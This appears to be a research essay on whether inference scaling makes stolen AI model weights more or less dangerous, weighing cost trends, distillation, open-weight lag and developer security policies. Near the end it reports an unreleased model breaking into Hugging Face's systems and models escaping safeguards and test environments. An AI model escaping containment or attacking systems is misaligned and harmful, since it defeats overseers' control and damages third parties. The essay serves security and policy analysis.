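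Zhu's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Real users don't, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026) notes among the study's limitations. Zhu's average includes many models that nobody looking for a bargain would pick. This can't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price among models of above-median ability fell by only 37% a year in Zhu's data. But Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

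Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the longest task that models can complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost. It used limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost, and the task length has kept doubling about every three months.

### How long a hundredfold barrier lasts

If a dangerous task costs 100 times what a group can pay, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the group can afford it after ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years.

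| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Better chips alone | 13 years |
| 1.7 times | Zhu, price per token across the market | 9 years |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 2 years |
| 13 times | Roodman and Bye | 1.8 years |
| 50 times | Within Epoch AI's range for token prices | 1.2 years |

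The rates are uncertain. For the science questions in GPQA, Gundlach and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5 times a year, so a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 1.9 to 5.1 years. If the fall starts at 75 times a year and slows steadily to 4.7 times over two years, a barrier around a newly reached ability lasts about 16 months. For an ability that is already two years old, another hundredfold fall would take three years.

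A thief doesn't get all of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in price to better chips, at about 1.4 times a year, better algorithms, at about three times, and shrinking profit margins. Shrinking margins don't help a thief, who never paid them. More importantly, much of the gain from better algorithms comes from new models that do the old job with less computation, which doesn't make the stolen model cheaper to run. In Zhu's data, the price of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The cost of running a fixed file falls faster than that, because better software can speed up existing weights and companies seldom cut the price of an old model even when it becomes cheaper to run. But better chips alone would take 13 years to cut the cost a hundredfold.

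So waiting helps a thief less than one would expect from the headline rates. Someone who stole a large model in 2026 and couldn't afford to run it would probably find, two or three years later, a newer and smaller model that could do the same task at a hundredth of the cost. If the newer model's developer had published the weights, the thief would have gained nothing from the earlier theft. If not, the thief would have to buy monitored access from the developer or steal again. The exception is a thief who can use the stolen model to train a smaller one, which takes more skill and compute than running it.

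The table also depends on the task staying the same. An attack on a defended network gets harder as the defenders' models improve, and the cost of running the best models has been rising. Someone attacking such a network needs the newest weights and the chips to run them, and can't wait for prices to fall. Few besides states and the larger criminal businesses have both the motive and the money for that.

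## Whether the extra compute ends up in the weights

A thief's cost per task also depends on how the developer used compute before the theft. With inference-during-training, the developer does much of the computation in advance, and the gain is stored in the weights. Ord's argument that theft had lost value holds only if companies used most of their new compute to answer users instead.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

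The clearest case of search turning into weights comes from the board game Go, an example Ord used in his essay for Forethought. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero around a neural network. Given a board position, the network estimates the probability that a skilled player would choose each possible move and the chance that the player whose turn it is will win. The network can choose a move with a single calculation, but it plays much better with a search procedure that calls it thousands of times per move to explore possible moves and replies.

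DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by alternating between two steps. In amplification, two copies of the network, both using search, played 25,000 games against each other. In distillation, the network learned to predict the moves that the search had preferred and the results of the games. The better network then guided a stronger search, which produced better games for the next round. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. Training ran for 40 days and 29 million games, until the network stopped learning from its own search.

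After training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Elo is a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. The rating without search is about the level of a human professional. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

Much of the skill had therefore ended up in the network, though far from all of it. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Someone who stole the file could get professional-level play by running the network once per move, because DeepMind had already run the 29 million training games. Gwern Branwen has pointed out that looking only a few moves ahead is enough to make such a network superhuman, so the thief would need only a little search to reach that level.

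### The same loop with language models

Ord described how a company might do this with a language model. It would start with a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train a new model to give the same final answers without the intermediate steps. The new model would be more capable at no extra cost per answer, and the company could then repeat the process with it.

Ord said it was not at all clear that this would work. Progress might level off quickly, each round might take too long, or the engineering might take years. Each new model might also need many more parameters to learn what the last one had worked out, so a thief would get a better model but need more hardware to run it. The training also needs a way to judge the model's output. Every game of Go has a winner, and mathematics and programming have checkable answers. For essays, Ord suggested generating many, editing them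 and keeping the best, but that depends on a judge who can be wrong.

Branwen thought OpenAI was already doing something like this. In his January 2025 reply to Kidd, he argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 finds the right answer after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. Most of the search would then happen in the developer's data centres, and customers would usually run the finished model with little search. This fits his comparison of search to a stimulant drug whose effect soon levels off.

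He also thought high running costs gave a developer a reason to hold a model back. If a model costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run, the developer can keep training better models that cost 100 times as much, then ten times, and eventually less than the usual amount. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had sold o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, at all. A month earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that o3-mini would outperform o1 on many coding tasks at a far lower cost.

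Branwen did not write about theft, so applying his argument to it is an inference. In Ord's equation, if pre-training takes 10²⁵ FLOP and generating ten billion answers of 100,000 tokens each takes 10²⁷, stealing the weights saves about 1% of the total compute. Suppose the developer instead spends the 10²⁷ FLOP during training, and the resulting model answers equally well in 1,000 tokens. The ten billion answers then take only 10²⁵ FLOP, and theft saves 99%. The total compute is nearly the same in both cases, but in the second the developer has done almost all of it before the weights are stolen.

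Nobody has shown that training can shorten answers a hundredfold without making them worse, but the result doesn't depend on a reduction that large. If the new model needs 10,000 tokens per answer, theft still saves 91%.

Branwen's account also changes which file is most worth stealing, since it may be an unreleased model that outsiders may not know exists. Ord raised a related problem with the EU AI Act, which requires oversight of a large model only when the company deploys it. A company could therefore make its best internal model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Regulators would have no reason to ask how well the company protects it.

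### Whether training compute levelled off

Ord's example assumed that training compute would stay at about the GPT-4 level. The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the largest models up to mid-2025, with a later estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
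| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 | Low precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Relies on vague company statements |

The largest training runs kept growing at about the earlier fivefold rate, according to Epoch AI. But the models with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o, so for 18 months OpenAI's gains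 came only from later stages of training. Ord's assumption was therefore roughly right for about two years for the models that most people used.

It probably didn't last much longer. Epoch AI expected the next GPT model to take more compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many industry watchers thought talk of the end of scaling was greatly exaggerated. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training.

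For 2026 there are only outside guesses. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) uses the memory and speed of each generation of AI chips to estimate the largest model that a company could afford to train and serve. Its estimate for 2026 is about 10 trillion parameters and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, some 60 times GPT-4's compute. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably this size and that GPT-5.5 possibly is, but neither company has published a figure. Li used a different method and got a similar estimate for GPT-5.5, 9.7 trillion parameters. The agreement makes both estimates somewhat more credible, though both methods are rough.

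If these guesses are even roughly right, stealing a leading model's weights now saves a thief more in training costs than it did with GPT-4, whereas Ord expected the savings to keep falling from GPT-4's level. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, more than six times what RAND cited for GPT-4.

### What companies spent on reinforcement learning

Ord's February essay assumed, correctly at the time, that reinforcement learning would take little compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models until late 2024 used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI would have spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. The new reasoning techniques could give the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

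With returns like that, companies quickly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months, and thought this pace could last little more than a year before it took up the whole training budget. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. A chart at Grok 4's launch showed about equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training.

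It isn't clear what xAI's chart measured. If it measured chip time, reinforcement learning may have taken only about a fifth as many FLOP as pre-training, because a model that writes out its attempts token by token leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Chip time is the better measure of what a thief gains, because it determines what the developer paid. If the chart measured chip time, about $245 million, half of the $490 million, went into reinforcement learning, and anyone who stole Grok 4 would have got the result without paying for it.

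Smaller companies seem to have done the same. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model.

The spending shows that companies put large amounts of inference into training, but not how much ability the models gained from it or whether a thief could use that ability without generating long answers.

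### Ord on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning

In his October 2025 essay *How well does RL scale?*, Ord argued that most of the gain requires long answers. He compared the two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement. In one, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

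Comparisons between later models gave him the same ratio. By his account, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's scores. GPT-5 had about the same advantage over o3 on tests of programming and science, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. He combined this ratio with the older estimates of how much inference can substitute for pre-training, and concluded that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the effect of a hundredfold increase in pre-training, the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

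Such a poor rate was acceptable while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the budget. A tenfold increase in it could then raise the total cost of training from just 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. After Grok 4, another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought the cheap gains were nearly over.

He also thought that reinforcement learning had mattered mostly because it taught models to use long chains of thought well. In the first reasoning models, it let them use chains about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed much more to the gains than the improvement at a fixed length did. A thief who takes such a model would get the ability to use long chains, but would still have to pay for the compute to generate them.

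One commenter objected that companies use reinforcement learning to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping, not to do more cheaply what a model can already do with more inference. GPT-5 with a huge budget therefore does much better than GPT-4 with the same budget. Ord agreed, but replied that the user then also has to pay for the longer thinking. Another commenter pointed out that if reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, the line on a logarithmic chart would move sideways but keep its slope. He guessed that the true penalty was smaller than Ord had estimated and would shrink with better training problems. Ord conceded that this part of his explanation didn't fully fit.

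Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence was thin, because both charts had few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of small training runs, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each multiplication of compute as a standard one. Epoch AI still agreed that extra inference often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already do, and that reinforcement learning alone does not seem to fit more reasoning steps into each calculation.

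The inefficiency Ord describes is much more of a problem for the developer than for a thief. If o1 needs three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score, and o3 needs three times as many as GPT-5, then someone who stole GPT-5 would pay for a ninth of the tokens that someone with o1 would need. OpenAI may have used its compute badly to get from o1 to GPT-5, but the thief wouldn't pay for any of it. Ord's figures therefore support both sides, since each step in training made a given result cheaper for whoever holds the weights, but the best results still needed long thinking.

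### Performance with little or no thinking

Scores at low thinking settings better reflect what the weights can do alone. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath with its thinking set to high, using about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with its thinking set to low, using about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold, according to Epoch AI, because each token of the newer model cost more.

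*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 test of OpenAI's newest flagship model on 37 sets of questions. The testers instructed the model to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it had produced no hidden reasoning. It answered 89% of the GPQA science questions correctly, compared with 77.3% for o1 in 2024 with unrestricted reasoning. Astra also scored 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 92% on ARC-AGI puzzles.

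The ARC-AGI figure is higher than the 87.5% that o3 reached with 57 million tokens per puzzle, but the two tests differ. Most questions in the newer suite need only a very short answer, whereas o3 had to produce complete grids for unpublished puzzles. Some of the GPQA questions may also have been in Astra's training data, since researchers have used them for years. Even so, answers that took long reasoning in 2024 seem to take little or none in 2026, so a thief with the newer weights would need very little compute to get them.

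Astra did much worse on puzzles that people solve by trial and error, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on the number puzzle KenKen. Adding meaningless text to the prompt helped on some tests. Astra's mathematics score rose by 12 points when the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500, presumably because the model could do more calculation while it processed them.

The testers also estimated that, without thinking, the longest task Astra can complete half the time is one that would take a person between 8 minutes and an hour. This estimate is shaky because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the question sets, so the testers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. Without these, the central estimate was two and a half hours. For an 80% success rate, the estimate was only one to two minutes with or without the imaginary sets.

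In AISI's hacking tests, where models had millions of tokens, the best ones had 80% time horizons of hours rather than minutes. Those were different models and tasks, so an exact comparison means little, but the gap is too wide to come from the choice of test alone. Training can't remove a long task's need for some of those tokens. A model that attacks a network has to issue commands and read the replies, and better weights can shorten only the thinking in between.

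Astra's scores don't prove that Branwen's loop works, because they could have another cause. Epoch AI notes that the ability to reason in a single calculation has grown exponentially and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be driving the growth. Larger models may be driving it instead. DeepSeek's small models, which learned from R1's worked solutions, show that distillation can move some ability into weights, but they still wrote out their reasoning.

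A thief wouldn't care where the ability came from, except that a larger model is harder to run. Answering the thousand hard questions one after another on a single rented server costs a thief about $33,000. Suppose a newer model needed only 5 tokens for every 43 the old one needed, as on FrontierMath, but was as large as Li estimates GPT-5.5 to be and so needed nine servers. At the same speed per token, the thief would have the answers in a week instead of two months, but would pay about $35,000.

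## What each view implied for the priority of weight security

Ord and Kidd each gave weight theft a few sentences in a longer piece, and the people who worried about a capability overhang were mostly discussing models that developers publish on purpose. Neither side wrote a security plan, so a company or government that wants practical advice has to work most of it out from their arguments.

### Controlling chips instead of files

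Ord wrote that when performance depends on inference, it matters less who has a model's weights and more who obtains inference compute. He didn't advise anyone to spend less on security, but a government that accepted his argument would have reason to move some effort from guarding weights to controlling chips and data centres, since the supply of chips would limit what a thief could do.

Ord's own report shows why that is hard. Because inference can run at many smaller sites, he expected chip export controls, data-centre monitoring and know-your-customer rules to become less effective. Know-your-customer rules would make cloud companies check who is renting their machines. If he is right on both counts, governments will have less control over compute as it becomes more important. Kidd added that export controls would probably have to adapt to specialised inference chips.

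Goemans and colleagues examined how cloud companies could respond to misuse that relies on heavy inference. Companies could check customers' identities, but critics have called this incompatible with privacy rules. They could scan customers' activity for signs of misuse such as pathogen development. For customers who rent bare hardware, that might require advances in confidential computing, a set of techniques for processing data while keeping it hidden from the machine's owner. Companies could also watch for unusual amounts of inference. The researchers favour combining these methods, so that a content warning together with a spike in compute might justify reading some of a customer's logs.

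A spike in inference use may be hard for a cloud company to notice. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, one hacking attempt would use about 1.5% of the 3.4 billion tokens that a DeepSeek server handled in a day. A customer who rents one server for a week looks like thousands of others. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that the inference needed for misuse will stay unusual enough for a cloud company to notice. Researchers are still working out which controls are feasible. *Beyond Training* sorts the proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale of technical readiness.

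Chip controls do more against a state that wants to run a stolen model at scale, because that takes many thousands of chips. They do little against anyone who wants to use the model for only a few tasks, and Leicht warned that governments might keep any surveillance powers they gained through such controls.

Even a developer who accepts Ord's argument has a reason not to postpone security work. RAND estimated in 2024 that protection against the most capable states might take around five years to develop. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a hundredfold cost barrier lasts two to three years, so a company that waited until running costs no longer protected it would start too late. Running costs never protected against a state that wanted to use the model for only a few tasks.

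### Guarding older and unfinished models

Ord compares a model that needs long thinking with an equally able model that answers with little computation, and the first is worth less to a thief. People who think theft became more dangerous are instead considering weights a developer already holds. The developer can't swap those weights for others, and each new way of using the model only adds to what a thief could do with them.

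This view implies that developers should set protection by what a model might do later, and published work partly supports it. Ord suggested that regulators could judge models by tests of specific abilities that assume large inference budgets. Goemans and colleagues think the most a model could ever do is becoming too hard to measure, and would ask which abilities "an actor with given resources" could draw out in a given time. Applying that question to stolen weights is an inference, but a natural one, and it calls for more caution about thieves than about customers. A developer can cut off a customer after a week, but it could not cut off a criminal business that ran the stolen weights for two years on three rented servers, which would cost about $1.3 million at $24 an hour each.

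Goemans and colleagues also want developers to keep testing models after release, whenever a new technique appears. If a test reveals a new danger, a developer can tighten the safeguards on its customers' access the same day, but it can't do this for weights that have already been stolen or leaked. Decisions about weight security therefore have to rest on a forecast of the overhang. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't yet rely heavily on such forecasts in safety decisions, though they think inference gains are among the easier ones to predict.

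For older models, this means a company should not move the weights to a less protected machine when it stops selling access. Only modest evidence supports spending much on this, since AISI found that older models gained less from large token budgets than newer ones did. Keeping fewer copies of a retired model would cost little and remove some of the risk.

Unfinished models may deserve more protection. According to Branwen, the most valuable file is often an internal model that nobody outside the company has heard of. Ord thought it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He was concerned that governments would lose track of progress, but they would also learn from these disclosures which unreleased models need guarding.

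Kidd partly agreed with both views. He expected smaller model files that are easier to steal, but fewer thieves able to afford the computing needed for reasoning. His position would justify stronger technical barriers to copying and less alarm about each thief. Later evidence has weakened both expectations, because some developers returned to very large models and hacking attempts turned out to cost only tens or hundreds of dollars.

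### Thieves and purposes

The table shows whether inference scaling raises or lowers the priority of weight security under each view, compared with a world in which developers had reached the same abilities through pre-training alone.

| Thief | A few dangerous tasks | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | Up for hacking, roughly unchanged for biology | Down, from a low starting point |
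| Firm, legal or criminal | Up | Down |
| State | Up | Down if it is short of chips, less so if the developer put the extra compute into training |
| The public after a leak | Up, until a comparable open-weight model appears | Down |

Ord gave the general direction of both columns. The split by type of thief is an inference from the costs and test results in earlier sections. The left-hand column goes up mainly because more models become good enough to be worth stealing, while the cost of a few long answers stays small. The entry for biology is the least certain because AISI's studies of token budgets didn't cover weapon-making.

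Firms and states have weaker motives for large-scale theft than the table may suggest. A firm couldn't openly sell access to a stolen model, and a state that wants industrial output from AI can often download a model nearly as good.

A state can combine a model with its own secrets, such as undisclosed software flaws, an advantage that neither Ord nor Kidd discussed. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. A government is unlikely to send its secrets to a foreign company's servers, so it needs a model on its own machines. If the best one isn't available for download, theft is one way to get it.

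### What theft adds when an open-weight model follows

How much a thief gains also depends on what he could download for free a few months later. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the lag. Scores for single models are also uncertain. In April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

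Most estimates of the lag in hacking are longer. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test, one for each end of the range. On short tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. But the lag was longer on the test where large token budgets matter more, so the open model didn't make up the difference by using more tokens.

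Several other estimates fall in or near AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

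The true lag may be longer still. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions.

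If open-weight models take four months to match a new model, a thief who copies it on release day gets a four-month head start on everyone else. An upload limit that made the copying take a month would cut this to three months, and getting the model to run would shorten it further. So where open-weight models follow quickly, even a defence that only slows a thief down removes a good part of what he gains.

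The lag weakens the case for security most where a task is fixed and an open model can already do it. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who wants such attacks would gain nothing by breaking into Anthropic or OpenAI. He doesn't need stolen weights to escape a developer's safeguards either. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. Price is also no obstacle. For tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI put the cost at $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

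Thieves who own little hardware also have less and less reason to steal weights. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Stolen weights can still give an attacker an advantage over open models in other cases. Being four to seven months behind is a disadvantage when the targets defend themselves with the newest models. A thief can also take a model before its release, which adds the developer's months of internal use to his lead, because the published lags count from release dates. And a developer may make a jump that others can't match quickly. In April 2026, AISI measured one of its largest increases in hacking ability, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its lag estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them.

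The lag also depends on companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek choosing to publish. If they stopped, or if a government restricted them, the closed models would keep their lead for longer and stealing one would become more rewarding. AISI also points out that the hacking results don't carry over to other fields. An open-weight developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data might never offer the knowledge a closed model contains.

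AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to find and repair flaws with the strongest closed models before attackers get something comparable without safeguards. On that reading, a leak on release day would deprive defenders of the whole period, even though a similar model would have reached the public anyway. Four months is already short for a hospital that has to replace old software. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing models with dangerous abilities, says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

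In a June 2026 Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight advances had made the debate over Anthropic's Mythos model moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just called on organisations to prepare for faster AI-enabled attacks. AISI's figures suggest that Uren's claim was premature, because the best open model it tested the following month matched closed models from before the April jump. Both sides advise repairing systems now.

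### What the developers promised

Anthropic has loosened its commitments on weight security. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set the security required at each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't meet a requirement in time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explains the 2026 change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it would otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. GovAI gives one of RAND's security levels as an example of such a commitment.

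Anthropic also gave feasibility as a reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a version of its announcement, it cited RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and needs help from national security agencies. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that division and adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and regular Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request outside review of those reports, according to the company's change log.

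These reasons concern what one company can achieve, while Ord's argument concerns what a thief gains. The two could support each other, because failing to keep out a state that is short of chips does less harm if a stolen model is worth less to that state. But Anthropic based its case on feasibility and competition, and both reasons would hold even if running a model cost nothing.

OpenAI ties security to tested abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development too for a model at "Critical". An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High triggers security controls in all three categories: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical.

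That gap soon mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking, and promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The overhang argument also recommends protecting models during training, but OpenAI was acting out of worry about what its own models might do while it developed and tested them.

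Google DeepMind published a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, say it focuses, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, on assessing and reducing risks before a model is deployed.

Under frameworks of this kind, a company that tests a model with a small token budget may conclude that the model is below the threshold and guard it less closely. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million tokens but only 3.1 hours with two million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI pushes developers towards larger budgets because, as Ord notes, it requires them to account for inference compute. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices line up with that code and with a Californian law and includes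 a section on managing security risks.

### The export control on weights

The United States briefly had a rule controlling the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and expanded controls on AI chips. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls it the first export control on model weights in US law.

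The new administration announced on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, told his staff not to enforce it. Companies therefore never had to comply with the control on weights.

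The department published the rule less than a month after OpenAI previewed o3. Officials justified it by citing military and intelligence uses, powerful hacking operations, mass surveillance, and weapons of mass destruction. In their example, a model trained on chemical or biological data gives amateurs the instructions and troubleshooting they need to make a weapon cheaply. An amateur would have only a few questions to ask, so higher running costs would barely affect him. The administration's reasons for dropping the rule concerned business and diplomacy, and the higher cost of inference isn't relevant to either.

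The rule combined both kinds of advice by restricting chips and weights together. But it covered only closed weights, so it would not have applied to a developer that chose to publish its weights. A similar gap has reappeared in 2026. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risk but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

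Public reports are a poor guide to how often people steal weights, because a careful thief goes unnoticed and a victim that discovers the theft may not disclose it. The leaks RAND counted date from 2023 and early 2024, before inference scaling became prominent, so they provide no evidence about whether it changed what thieves do.

Two later incidents show how attackers can get around weight security or test it from within. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system on top of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Goemans and colleagues cite it as an example of someone increasing a model's abilities with their own software. Because the group worked through Anthropic's product, it didn't need to steal weights or buy chips, but Anthropic could detect and disrupt the operation, which a developer can't do when attackers run a stolen copy.

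The other incident happened in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI did not lose its weights. Axios describes the incident as one of several cases in which models escaped their safeguards and test environments. RAND's levels classify outside attackers and disloyal staff, and don't obviously cover a model that can break out of its test environment. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, took this as evidence that open models help defenders as well as attackers.

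### Protection beyond the weights

Goemans and colleagues class weight security as model-level governance, a group of measures that depend on what a model can do by itself. Their main advice is to complement these measures rather than replace them. They expect each extra unit of effort on the model to achieve less as more ability comes from inference, software and special data.

The paper proposes rules for several other parties. Companies would need internal policies, such as an extra review before they deploy a model with longer reasoning. Firms that build much stronger systems on top of someone else's model would take on some of the developer's duties. Cloud companies would watch for misuse as far as privacy law allows. None of these rules would reach a thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines, and the paper acknowledges that rules for organisations also work poorly for open-weight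 models.

Goemans and colleagues accept that some obstacles may prove insurmountable, but they argue that preparation should start now, because waiting until model-level measures have visibly failed would leave governments with nothing ready. Critics might reply that it is too early, and that spreading effort over so many measures would create a patchwork.

For cases that get past every other control, the paper recommends what it calls societal resilience, which means making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. In biology, the United States already plans to require federally funded researchers to order DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Such screening can stop a buyer regardless of which model gave them advice.
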